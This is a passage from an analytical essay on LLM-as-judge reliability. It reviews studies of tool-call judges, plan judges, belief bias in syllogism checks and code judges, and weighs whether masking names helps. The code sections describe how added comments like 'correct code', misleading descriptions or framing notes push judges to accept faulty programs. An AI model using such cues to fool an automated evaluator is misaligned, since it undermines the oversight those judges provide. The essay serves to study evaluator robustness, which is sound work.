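### Judges that favour what they can see

*Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check the values an agent passes to a tool, such as the ID of a hire car. The judge reads the recent history of the task and one proposed value, then scores how likely the value is to be correct, from 0 to 1. Five of the seven judges were open language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. The other two, CLM and Jev, were built to return a probability instead of text. None of the seven was a general-purpose frontier model.

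Developers often shorten what a judge reads, because agents produce very long records. Ma and colleagues kept only the last few steps and the first 1,000 characters of each tool's output. In one example, the correct car ID appeared 2,946 characters into a search result, so the four judges could not see where it came from, and all of them rejected it.

For each judge, Ma and colleagues set a pass mark that 80% of correct values would reach. They then compared correct values that appeared in the visible conversation with correct values whose source had been cut when the conversation was shortened. On a benchmark of multi-step tasks, the judges' acceptance rates were 56 to 81 percentage points lower for values whose source had been cut.

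In a controlled experiment, Ma and colleagues tested what judges do when the source of a value is missing. In 257 cases, they moved a correct value from the user's request to the output of an earlier tool call, where it appeared in a list with seven wrong values. In one version, the correct value was second in the list, where the judge could see it. In the other, it was last, beyond the 1,000-character limit. The first value, which was wrong, was visible in both versions.

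Accuracy here means AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the range across the four judges given this test.

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Source of the correct value visible | 91.9% to 99.9% |
| Source hidden | 39.8% to 49.0% |
| Source hidden, compared only with the visible wrong value | 26.7% to 39.9% |

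In the last row, the judges usually scored the wrong value, which they could see, higher than the correct value, whose source they could not see. If they had only become uncertain, that row would be close to 50%.

In this experiment, a judge without enough evidence relied on the visible text instead of giving a middling score or saying that it couldn't tell. Masking could cause the same problem because it also hides evidence. For example, the contact-centre plan asked T2S, the database tool, to find changes of mood during a call. Under a full mask, the judge can't read that the database lacks this information, but it can see an instruction that closely matches the user's question, so it might well give the step full marks.

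An incomplete mask resembles the experiment even more closely. If a program replaces a customer's name with COMPANY_A in the user's request but leaves the real name in the tool call, the value in the call has no visible source, and the judge may reject it. Using the same placeholder in both places prevents this. A placeholder also marks where something is missing, and judges might handle that better than text that breaks off. Ma and colleagues did not test placeholders.

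Judges do not always use the relevant information they are shown. Some tools have default values for settings the user does not mention. On a benchmark where judges could read every default in the tool's definition, they still accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than correct values from the conversation. This weakens the case for masking tool names, which relies on the judge to find a tool's limits in its description and apply them.

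The judges also accepted wrong values too readily when the text did contain a matching value. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values and added passages from the task's history in which those values happened to appear. Three of the four judges then accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values. The fourth, Qwen3.8-27B, was the largest language model and accepted only two.

The proposed remedy, DeRef, uses a second model that reads the full history but not the proposed value, and writes down what the value should be and where it comes from. The judge then reads this note along with its usual shortened text. In the hidden-source experiment, AUROC rose to between 98.4% and 99.6%.

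The helper has to see the full evidence. On the multi-step benchmark, AUROC for Qwen3.8-27B was 95.1% when the helper's notes came from the full history and 85.5% when the helper read only the judge's shortened text. The helper also works better if it can't see the answer being judged. When Ma and colleagues showed it the proposed value, it endorsed wrong values up to six times as often.

A similar arrangement might suit masked plans. A helper that knows the real tools could note that a step needs data on changes within a call and that TOOL_B does not have it. The masked judge would get the fact it needs without the tool's name. This is untested, and the notes could reveal a tool's identity or mislead the judge. When Ma and colleagues replaced a correct value in the notes with a wrong one, the judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the three benchmarks.

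### Telling a judge what to ignore

The alternative to masking something is to tell the judge to ignore it. In their benchmark, Verma and colleagues do this with the values in tool calls, instructing the judge to assess only structure and not to penalise a plan for wrong or placeholder values. They don't do this with tool names, which the judge must consider when scoring whether a plan chose the right tools.

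It contains 3,808 tasks, each with an easy, a medium and a hard wording. The harder wordings are vaguer, but the correct plan stays the same. Five models wrote plans and six judges scored them, with and without a reference plan. Verma and colleagues compared each score with a rule-based scorer's. If the judge gives 1 and the scorer gives 1/3, they differ by 2/3, so their agreement is 1/3. The table shows the best judge's agreement for each wording, averaged over the four criteria and the five models.

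| Wording | Without a reference plan | With a reference plan |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 92.1% | QwQ-32B, 94.0% |
| Medium | GPT-5.4, 87.7% | QwQ-32B, 90.0% |
| Hard | GPT-5.4, 79.7% | QwQ-32B, 83.4% |

On hard wordings without a reference plan, agreement varied widely around the averages, from 69.0% to 84.6%, depending on the judge and on which model wrote the plans.

These percentages make the judges look better than they are. The prompt tells judges to give a plan a 1 unless they see a clear fault, and a judge that gave every plan a 1 would do well on this measure. Its agreement with the scorer would equal the average score the plans should get. Verma and colleagues publish those averages, so the next table compares their judges with one that always gives a 1, for hard wordings without a reference plan. Slightly different ways of averaging could shift the comparison by a point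 or two.

| Model that wrote the plans | Judge that always gives 1 | Average of the six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.5% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 70.6% |

On plans from Llama-3.3-70B, the real judges did no better than a judge that never finds a fault. They clearly beat it only on plans from GPT-5.4 and SmolLM3-3B. Changing the default score from 1 to 0.5 raised agreement by 4.1 points for Llama-3.1-8B's plans and 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B's, but by no more than 1 point for the other models' plans. High agreement is therefore weak evidence that a judge checked the structure, and it does not show that the judge ignored the values.

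Detailed scoring rules helped in most cases. Verma and colleagues compared their full prompt with a short one that asked for the same four scores but left out the scoring rules and the instruction to ignore values. When Qwen3-32B judged plans from Llama-3.3-70B, the full prompt raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points. When QwQ-32B judged plans from SmolLM3-3B, the full prompt raised agreement by 3.9 points on easy wordings and 2.4 on medium ones, but lowered it by 0.8 points on hard ones. Because the short prompt left out both the rules and the instruction, these results don't show whether the instruction had any effect. A cleaner test would change only the values in a plan and check whether the score changed.

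Reference plans helped QwQ-32B but lowered average agreement by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini-2.5-Pro. To find out why, Verma and colleagues gave two judges a reference plan from an unrelated task. On hard wordings, Gemini-2.5-Pro's agreement was 84.6% with no reference and 78.9% with either the correct or the unrelated one. QwQ-32B stayed between 84.4% and 84.6% in all three conditions. Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini-2.5-Pro anchors on whatever reference it is given. However, the equal averages do not prove that it gave the same scores to the same plans.

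One example concerns a plan to investigate an unexpectedly large cloud-computing bill. Without a reference, Gemini-2.5-Pro noticed that a tool needed an input that no earlier step had produced. When it was shown the reference, it missed the problem and gave the order of the steps full marks.

This complicates the use of reference plans to make up for what a full mask hides. A masked judge can check little except whether the placeholders match, so it may rely on the reference even more heavily and would find it harder to recognise a good alternative. When a human annotator checked the rule-based scorer on 120 hard plans, they disagreed partly over pairs of tools such as `validate_jurisdictional_limits` and `assess_jurisdictional_limits`, which the scorer counted as different tools but the annotator accepted in place of each other. Placeholders such as TOOL_D and TOOL_H would hide that resemblance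 from a judge.

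## Judging an argument's validity when its content is believable

Tool names are a hard case for masking because they often contain information a judge needs. Formal logic is a simpler case because whether a textbook argument's conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on its subject. A judge should therefore lose nothing if letters replace the subject matter, including ordinary nouns such as "students" as well as the names of particular things. Psychologists have studied how people handle such arguments for decades, and many experiments have now tested language models on them.

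### Validity and belief bias

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can have false premises. Most experiments use syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories. The four below have the same form. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses the first two to show how content sways people.

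| | Believable | Less believable | Invented words | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise | All students read. | All students read. | All blargs are zimons. | All A are B. |
| Premise | Some people who read write essays. | Some people who read are professors. | Some zimons are glorps. | Some B are C. |
| Conclusion | Some students write essays. | Some students are professors. | Some blargs are glorps. | Some A are C. |

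None of the four is valid. If A is cats, B is animals and C is dogs, then all A are B and some B are C, but no A are C. People often accept the essay version anyway, but are much less likely to accept the professor version. This tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable is called *belief bias*. Lampinen and colleagues cite a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard in which people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

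Belief bias also leads people to reject valid arguments. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) gives the example "all canines are cats, all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats". The conclusion is absurd, but the argument has the same form as "all labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, so some dogs are canines". Both are valid on the traditional assumption that every category has at least one member.

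Believability is partly a matter of opinion. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same professor argument as an example of one that agrees with common sense.

### Early language models compared with people

Lampinen and colleagues released their first results in 2022 and later added a comparison with people. They wrote new problems because the classic ones might have been in a model's training data. Each problem had a version that fitted common beliefs, one that contradicted them and one that used nonsense words. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2, much the same instructions as 625 people recruited online.

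The effect of content varied by task. In the easiest task, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". Accuracy was high, and content made no detectable difference. On syllogisms, people and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic pointed to the same answer. In the third task, they chose which cards to turn over to test a rule, and people and most of the models did better when the rule described a realistic situation.

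On syllogisms, the main error was judging an invalid argument valid because its conclusion was believable. Most models, like most people, were more sensitive to the logic when the conclusion was unbelievable.

The nonsense versions are the closest to a masking experiment. People and models leaned slightly towards calling these arguments valid. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, leaned strongly that way whether or not the arguments were valid. Masking the nouns would have stopped those two from favouring believable conclusions, but they would then have called most of the invalid arguments valid.

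### The gap in recent models

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested ten open models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built 1,280 syllogisms from sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines, and tested the models on 384 of them. Each model judged the arguments twice, once with an immediate answer and once after writing out its reasoning. The table averages the published accuracies over the ten models.

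| Argument | Conclusion | Immediate answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | believable | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Valid | unbelievable | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Invalid | believable | 79.6% | 92.2% |
| Invalid | unbelievable | 92.5% | 96.5% |

They summarise the four accuracies in one number, the *content effect*:

CE = ½ [(A₁ − A₂) + (A₄ − A₃)],

where A₁ to A₄ are the accuracies in the order of the table's rows. A model that ignores believability scores zero. So does a model that calls every argument valid, which is why the content effect means little without the accuracy beside it.

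When models answered immediately, the content effect averaged 23.4 percentage points, ranging from 6.3 for Qwen3-32B to 41.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. When they reasoned in writing first, the average fell to 5.3, though Qwen3-32B barely changed, at 6.4. If a judge gives one-word verdicts, letting it reason first is simpler than masking and removes most of the bias.

The pattern of errors differs from that of the older models. When these models answered immediately, unbelievable conclusions lowered their accuracy on valid arguments by 34 points, while believable conclusions lowered their accuracy on invalid arguments by only 13 points. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 29% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

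Removing the bias does not necessarily make a model more accurate. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models represent "valid" and "true" in similar ways internally, and that pushing a model's internal state towards "true" can flip its verdict on validity. They then shifted the internal state of Qwen2.5-32B in a direction meant to separate the two ideas. Its content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but its accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Similarly, Valentino and colleagues reduced the content effect in Gemma 2 9B from 8.5 to 1.9, but its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 83.3%. In both cases the errors depended less on whether the content was believable but did not become much rarer, and a mask could have the same result.

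Stronger models have much less bias to remove. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. They compared accuracy when logic and belief agree with accuracy when they conflict. The gap averaged 10.8 points but was under 2 points for the four most accurate models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6. Newer models probably do at least as well on isolated syllogisms.

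The large gaps that Poddar and colleagues report for weaker models are less reliable. Half of their syllogisms use nonsense words, and they count a nonsense conclusion as unbelievable. Their published totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that answered "invalid" every time would therefore show a gap of 52 points.

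Llama 3.2 3B has the largest reported gap, 46.9 points, and it recognised only 16% of the valid arguments. A model that answered "invalid" just as often, regardless of content, would show a gap of about 43 points, so very little of the reported gap is belief bias. The formula used by Bertolazzi and colleagues avoids this problem because it compares arguments only with others of the same validity.

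### What happens when letters replace the words

If hiding the content turns two arguments into the same text, a judge that gives the same text the same verdict cannot favour the more believable one. This removes belief bias, and accuracy then depends on how well the model handles abstract arguments. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats accuracy on abstract syllogisms as an upper bound for a debiased model. The results for GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla suggest that it isn't an upper bound for every model.

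Poddar and colleagues don't report accuracy on nonsense words separately, but it must be high for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of all items correctly, and half of them use nonsense words. Even if all its errors fell in that half, it would have judged about 99% of that half correctly. It also gave the same verdict on the ordinary and nonsense versions of an argument 99.2% of the time, so masking would change almost none of its verdicts.

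For Llama 3.1 8B, the two verdicts matched only 75.6% of the time. For Llama 3.2 3B, they matched 92.1% of the time, mainly because the model judged nearly every argument invalid. Its overall accuracy was 59.2%.

The form of the replacement matters too. In *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of rewriting English syllogisms with Gemini 3 Flash. They were competing in SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, on a task in which systems judge validity regardless of plausibility. The task's measure of content effect also counts a general preference for one verdict as bias.

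| Form of the argument | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 92.1% | 10.6 |
| Predicate–argument notation | 77.5% | 8.2 |
| First-order logic, with symbols such as ∀ and → | 96.9% | 3.2 |
| Plain sentences such as "All B are A" | 99.0% | 2.1 |

All three rewrites reduced the bias, but one of them lowered accuracy by almost 15 points. Plain English with letters for the nouns did best. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) also found that familiar notation helps. Its small model, Qwen 3 4B, translated arguments for a logic program more successfully when it wrote formulas in LaTeX, which is common in training data, than when it used the program's own syntax.

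Once an argument is in a standard form, a model no longer has to judge it. Take an example from SemEval's training data, slightly shortened: not all canines are fish, no fish are mammals, therefore every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true. A system like that of Muhamad and colleagues would check the argument in three steps:

1. The language model rewrites it as "Some A are not B. No B are C. All A are C."
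2. A program identifies the type of each sentence (*all*, *no*, *some* or *some not*) and the position of B, the term that the premises share.
3. The program looks up the combination in a table. There are 256 possible forms and 24 of them are valid. This one is not, so the program rejects the argument.

On the competition's final English test, this method judged every argument correctly, with no content effect. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also got a perfect score with a translation step and a table. But the improvement was small, because Gemini 3 Flash judged 98.4% of the final test arguments correctly from the original wording.

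The competition's combined score makes such differences look larger than they are. One entry with 99.48% accuracy, or about one mistake in 190 arguments, scored 57.68 out of 100. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* criticises the score for penalising accurate systems too heavily on a small test.

At least one of the model's errors is also debatable. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the argument that no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. The argument is invalid according to the answer key, and Muhamad and colleagues attribute the model's answer to the believable conclusion. But the conclusion follows from the second premise as long as bikes exist. Muhamad and colleagues make the same kind of assumption in their table, where they list "all B are C, all A are B, so some A are C" as valid. A judge's instructions should state whether categories can be empty, or the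 judge may look biased when it is only following a different convention.

For the renaming to be consistent, the translation step must give each term one new name and never give two terms the same name. In the SemEval example, fish do not "belong to the class of mammals" and canines fall "under the category of mammals", so both phrases need the same letter.

Muhamad and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in other languages. Their program treated the Italian singular *pianta* and plural *piante* ("plant" and "plants") as different terms. In a French version of another argument, "dog" and "canine" both became *chien*. This turned "every dog is a canine" into "every dog is a dog", and the program rejected a valid argument.

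A model may need training to produce faithful abstractions. In *AbstRaL*, Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025) taught small models to solve school maths problems with symbols in place of numbers. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models often wrote abstract solutions that did not fit the problem, so the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and closeness to a reference solution.

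### From syllogisms to another model's argument

Classifying a syllogism is close to judging because the model reads a complete argument, including its conclusion, and gives a verdict on one criterion. These experiments are therefore better evidence about LLM judges than the studies of how models choose tools. But researchers wrote the arguments by hand or from templates, and arguments written by other models differ from these.

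Half of the conclusions in Bertolazzi and colleagues' data are false, whereas a capable model usually argues for something plausible. Suppose a judge reads 100 arguments with believable conclusions, of which 80 are valid and 20 are not. At the study's average accuracies for immediate answers, it would be right about 94 times and would seem reliable, yet it would miss four of the 20 faulty arguments. If it reasoned in writing first, it would miss one or two. Such a judge would rarely see unbelievable conclusions, where the large errors occur, so the overall content effect is a poor guide to how much a mask would help it.

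Real arguments are also longer, leave premises unstated, include irrelevant remarks and use rules with exceptions. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise their conclusions when new evidence conflicts with what they believe. It found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. This suggests that believable content can affect reasoning beyond syllogisms, though the test didn't measure judgments of formal validity.

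SemEval added irrelevant premises to some of its syllogisms. On these, translation still helped, but accuracy was no longer perfect. Gemini 3 Flash was right on 95.8% of the English ones from the original wording and 98.9% with translation and a table. On a version in 12 languages, the figures were 87.0% and 90.6%.

In some of the remaining errors, the translating model picked an irrelevant sentence as a premise or turned an invalid argument into a valid one. This is worrying for grading, because a judge that saw only the translation would approve an argument the writer hadn't made. The risk is probably greater with free prose, where the translator has to decide what the writer meant and may tend to choose a reading that makes the argument valid.

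Telling the judge more about the task may not be enough. In one of their prompts, Poddar and colleagues included four solved examples, one of which had a believable conclusion that did not follow from the premises. Average accuracy was 79.1% with the examples and 82.7% without them.

### Arguments that depend on what their words mean

In a syllogism, the inference depends only on words such as "all", "some", "no" and "not". Many everyday arguments depend on other words. "Sam is a bachelor, so Sam is unmarried" is a sound inference for anyone who knows what a bachelor is. Masking the words with letters turns it into "Sam is A, so Sam is B", which a judge ought to reject because nothing now connects the premise to the conclusion.

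Choosing the masked words more carefully is sometimes enough. The inference "if puddles are bigger than seas, then seas are smaller than puddles" stays valid when invented nouns such as "kleegs" and "feps" replace "puddles" and "seas", but not when letters also replace "bigger" and "smaller". A masking program that handles ordinary prose would need to identify the words the inference depends on, which is already much of the judge's job.

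Masking can also make a bad argument look good. *RULEBREAKERS* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2024) starts from an argument like this: Anne is either in Stockholm or somewhere in Sweden, and she is not in Sweden, so she is in Stockholm. The form "P or Q, not Q, therefore P" is valid. But Stockholm is in Sweden, so the conclusion contradicts the second premise, and most people would refuse to draw it. If Germany replaces Sweden, the argument is fine.

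Chan and colleagues built 12,800 such pairs and tested seven models, including GPT-4o. Most did poorly, partly because they applied the logical rule too rigidly. A pair counts as correct only if the model rejects the absurd argument and accepts the sensible one, so random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. If placeholders replaced the cities and countries, the two arguments in each pair would be identical, and a judge that always gives identical text the same verdict would get every pair wrong.

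Whether that is a failure depends on what the judge was asked to check. A judge of formal validity should accept both arguments, but one asked whether a reader should believe the conclusion needs to know where Stockholm is. Most people who ask for a check of an argument's "logic" probably want both questions considered to some degree.

If an argument relies on unstated facts, one way to mask it is to add those facts as premises before replacing its words with letters. For example, "All bachelors are unmarried, Sam is a bachelor, so Sam is unmarried" is still valid after the replacement. A masked judge can then check whether the conclusion follows, and a judge that sees the real words could check whether the added premise is true.

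For Anne, the added premise is that everyone in Stockholm is in Sweden. The argument is still formally valid, but its premises now contradict one another. The two original premises imply that Anne is in Stockholm, so the added one implies that she is in Sweden, which contradicts the second original premise. A masked judge can detect this from the letters alone, but it would need to be told to check whether the premises can all be true together, as well as whether the conclusion follows.

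## Judging code after its variables are renamed

Consistently renaming a program's local variables doesn't change its output, just as replacing the nouns in a syllogism doesn't change its validity. Researchers can also check whether a program is correct by running it, so they can tell whether renaming changes a judge's verdicts and whether it makes them more or less accurate.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment of this kind in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They gave LLM judges a programming task and a program, without tests or a reference solution, and asked whether the program did what the task required. Each judge wrote out its reasoning and then answered "correct" or "incorrect".

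### Six changes that leave the output alone

The programs came from entrants in beginners' contests on AtCoder, a competitive programming site. Moon and colleagues chose 200 problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, for a total of 2,000 programs. The incorrect ones run but give wrong answers, so a judge can't reject them for an obvious error such as failing to compile. The researchers deleted every original comment because comments could also influence the judge.

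In one task, the program has to find how long a group of people needs to travel between six cities in five stages, each with a vehicle of a different size. One correct solution stores the smallest capacity in a variable called `neck`, presumably short for "bottleneck". After renaming, a line such as `neck = min(neck, int(input()))` might read `qHzRtVbLmXwKdPsYcJfNgAuE = min(qHzRtVbLmXwKdPsYcJfNgAuE, int(input()))`.

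Moon and colleagues tried six changes to the code separately. One gave variables random 24-letter names, four added comments, and one added a function that the program never calls. The six judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

With six judges, five languages and two kinds of program, each change gives 60 comparisons. Moon and colleagues summarise them as a *mean absolute deviation*,

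MAD = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ′ − aᵢ|,

where aᵢ is a judge's accuracy on the original programs, aᵢ′ is its accuracy on the changed ones, and n is the number of comparisons. A judge that ignored the change would score zero. Moon and colleagues report four of the values below, and the values for "correct code" and the expert's comment are averages of their published results.

| Change to the program | MAD (points) | Usual effect on the judge |
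|---|---|---|
| The comment "correct code" | 16.2 | more lenient |
| Comments that misdescribe what the program does | 15.3 | harsher |
| A comment that a beginner wrote it | 5.6 | harsher |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 4.3 | more lenient |
| A function that is never called | 3.1 | no clear direction |
| A comment that an expert wrote it | 1.7 | mixed |

MAD measures only the size of each change, so random variation between runs would also push it above zero. The direction of the changes is therefore better evidence than their size. Renaming made judges more lenient in 80% of the comparisons, meaning they accepted more correct programs or more incorrect ones.

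### More lenient, and less accurate

On Python, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on correct programs rose from 64.2% to 73.0% after variables were renamed, while its accuracy on incorrect programs fell from 80.7% to 69.0%. It accepted about 146 out of 200 correct programs instead of 128, and about 62 out of 200 incorrect ones instead of 39.

The judge's overall accuracy barely changed after renaming, from 72.5% to 71.0%, because the two changes nearly cancel. But the share of accepted programs that were correct fell from 77% to 70%, which is a real loss for a developer who uses the judge to decide which programs to keep.

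The next table averages the published changes over the five languages.

| Judge | Accuracy on correct programs | Accuracy on incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +5.3 | −10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +3.8 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o | −0.3 | −4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.1 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.3 | −1.2 |

After the variables were renamed, GPT-4o accepted 4.5 points more of the incorrect programs and slightly fewer of the correct ones, so it had become worse at telling them apart. Greater leniency alone would have made it accept more of both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash seem to have become both more lenient and worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

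In a case study by Moon and colleagues, a judge correctly rejected a faulty program but accepted it after each of three changes. When a comment praising the code was added, the judge's reasoning stayed sound and only its final verdict was wrong, whereas changing the variable names made the reasoning wrong as well. This is a single example, but it too suggests that strange names made the program harder to follow.

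### A placeholder is also a surface cue

Moon and colleagues repeated the test with random names of 1, 2, 8, 12, 16, 24 and 48 letters to see whether name length mattered, using only Gemini 2.0 Flash and Python. One-letter names made the judge harsher than the original names did, while names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and this leniency grew with length.

The judge's verdicts depended on which meaningless names replaced the originals. If only the loss of the original names mattered, the verdicts should have been roughly the same for every replacement. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication, whereas people generally find long random names harder to read.

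Another possible cause is the program's total length. In a separate test, Moon and colleagues added up to eight unused functions to each Python program. Adding eight made the average program more than five times as long, and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of the incorrect programs, compared with 37% before the functions were added. Long variable names also lengthen a program, especially when the original names were short.

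The original names were probably short. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found that variable names had a median length of about two characters in a different collection of contest problems and about eight in a collection of more ordinary Python classes. Contest programs like those that Moon and colleagues used may therefore have had few informative names. If so, the experiment measured the effect of adding long random strings more than the effect of hiding meaningful names.

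Masking tool names would often shorten the text instead of lengthening it, since `stripe_get_invoice` has 18 characters and TOOL_A has six. If a judge scores a plan lower after masking, the cause may be the loss of a bias toward Stripe or just the plan's shorter length. Using the same style of placeholder in every plan being compared should protect their ranking better than their absolute scores. A general shift in leniency still changes how many plans reach a fixed pass mark.

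### Deleting comments and writing tests

Comments changed the verdicts much more than variable names did. Adding the comment "correct code" at the top raised Llama 3.1 70B's acceptance rate from 49.0% to 83.3% for correct Python programs and from 16.5% to 41.9% for incorrect ones. Misleading comments had a similarly large effect in the opposite direction. In one case, the judge took a false description of the code as fact and used it to justify rejecting a correct program.

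Comments are also easier to remove than names. Variables need names, so a mask has to replace each one with a placeholder, but it can simply delete a comment. If the criterion is whether the code works, and the judge has the task description, deleting comments removes the stronger cue and loses little information the judge needs. A masking program should still keep comments that affect compilation, such as Go's `//go:build` lines, which control whether the compiler includes a file.

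Moon and colleagues also tested whether a more careful procedure would reduce the bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash first wrote at least three test cases from the task description. It then judged each Python program by reasoning through those cases without running the code.

| | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judgment, original names | 79.7% | 63.5% |
| Direct judgment, random names | 84.3% | 51.8% |
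| With test cases, original names | 63.8% | 69.7% |
| With test cases, random names | 69.5% | 62.3% |

The test cases reduced the loss of accuracy on incorrect programs from 11.7 points to 7.4, but the shift on correct programs grew slightly, from 4.7 points to 5.7. The judge's average accuracy on the unchanged programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Across all six changes, MAD fell from 5.2 to 4.2 on correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 on incorrect ones.

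Where it is safe to run the code, the judge could write the test cases and a program could run them. The tests could still be wrong, but their results would not depend on what the variables were called.

### Later tests of code judges

All six judges date from 2024 or early 2025 and are several generations old. Two studies from 2026 tested newer judges, but neither renamed variables.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao and colleagues attached short notes to code without changing the code itself. They used 5,352 pairs from an existing benchmark, each with a good and a bad answer to a coding problem. The judge saw every pair in both orders and had to pick the better answer. The note always favoured or described the first answer, for example by calling it a refined version of the second.

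The clearest results come from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small open model that specialises in code. The table shows its accuracy on the code-generation pairs. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how often the model chose the first answer.

| Note about the first answer | First answer is better | Second answer is better | Chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 58.4% |
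| Confident, constructive tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 92.1% |
| Refined version | 86.9% | 16.8% | 85.1% |
| From a well-known model | 66.1% | 38.7% | 63.7% |
| Extended, detailed response | 30.4% | 72.1% | 29.1% |

The judge averaged between 50% and 53% in every row, so it was close to guessing with or without a note, but the notes changed which way it guessed. A well-known model's name had a much smaller effect than a note about tone. A later section covers the names of authors and models on ordinary prose.

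When Zhao and colleagues asked the judge the same question twice, it gave the same verdict 58.6% of the time without a note and 86.1% of the time with the note about tone. The bias made the judge more consistent but not more accurate, so repeating a judgment does not protect against a cue that is present every time.

The results for the other two judges are much weaker evidence. Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases, and the published accuracies leave out the rest. The third judge, an unspecified GPT model, was the only one that might have shown how a stronger judge behaves. But its published changes in accuracy match Qwen3-4B's to two decimal places for all 11 notes on all three tasks. Independent runs of two different models would not produce that, so the GPT figures are probably a mistake.

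*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, by Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026), tests a more capable judge. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and programming tools sometimes get it wrong. Gheyi and colleagues collected 226 real cases from Java tools. In 185, the new program no longer compiled, and in the other 41 it compiled but behaved differently. The judge saw the program before and after, and had to say whether the refactoring was sound, broke compilation or changed behaviour.

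GPT-5.4 was right in 93.8% of cases and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 80.5%. Always answering "compilation error" would have scored 81.9%, so only GPT-5.4's result is impressive. The set contained no sound refactorings, so the accuracy figures don't measure false alarms.

Gheyi and colleagues then added harmless material to the original program, such as comments, unused variables and extra classes, and the verdicts stayed largely the same. This suggests that some of the clutter that affected older judges has little effect on newer ones. However, the test did not rename the existing variables, and the added comments made no claims about quality. It remains unknown how a current model would respond to the changes Moon and colleagues made.

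The study also shows how to combine a judge with real tests. If a judge flagged a refactoring as changing the program's behaviour, it had to write a test that revealed the difference. The researchers' software ran that test on both versions, and the verdict counted only if the outcomes differed.

### How well models understand code without names

When variables are renamed, a judge has to work out what the code does from its structure alone. Several studies have tested this ability, usually by asking a model to predict a program's output. A judge does something similar when it checks code without running it, but it also has to give a verdict.

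Names can help a model get the right answer with little understanding of the code. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`. Asked for the output, a model recognised the name and used the standard formula instead of following the code. This works if the method is correct, but if it contains a mistake, the formula gives the answer the programmer intended, and a judge that reasoned this way would approve faulty code. Hiding the name could then improve the verdict.

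Le, Pham and colleagues compared four kinds of replacement name: a numbered label such as `var1`, a string of characters that look alike, a term from an unrelated field such as medicine, and a misleading name, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers. The table averages their results for GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

| Names in the code | Ordinary classes | Contest problems |
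|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Numbered labels | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alike strings | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from another field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading names | 81.1% | 87.2% |

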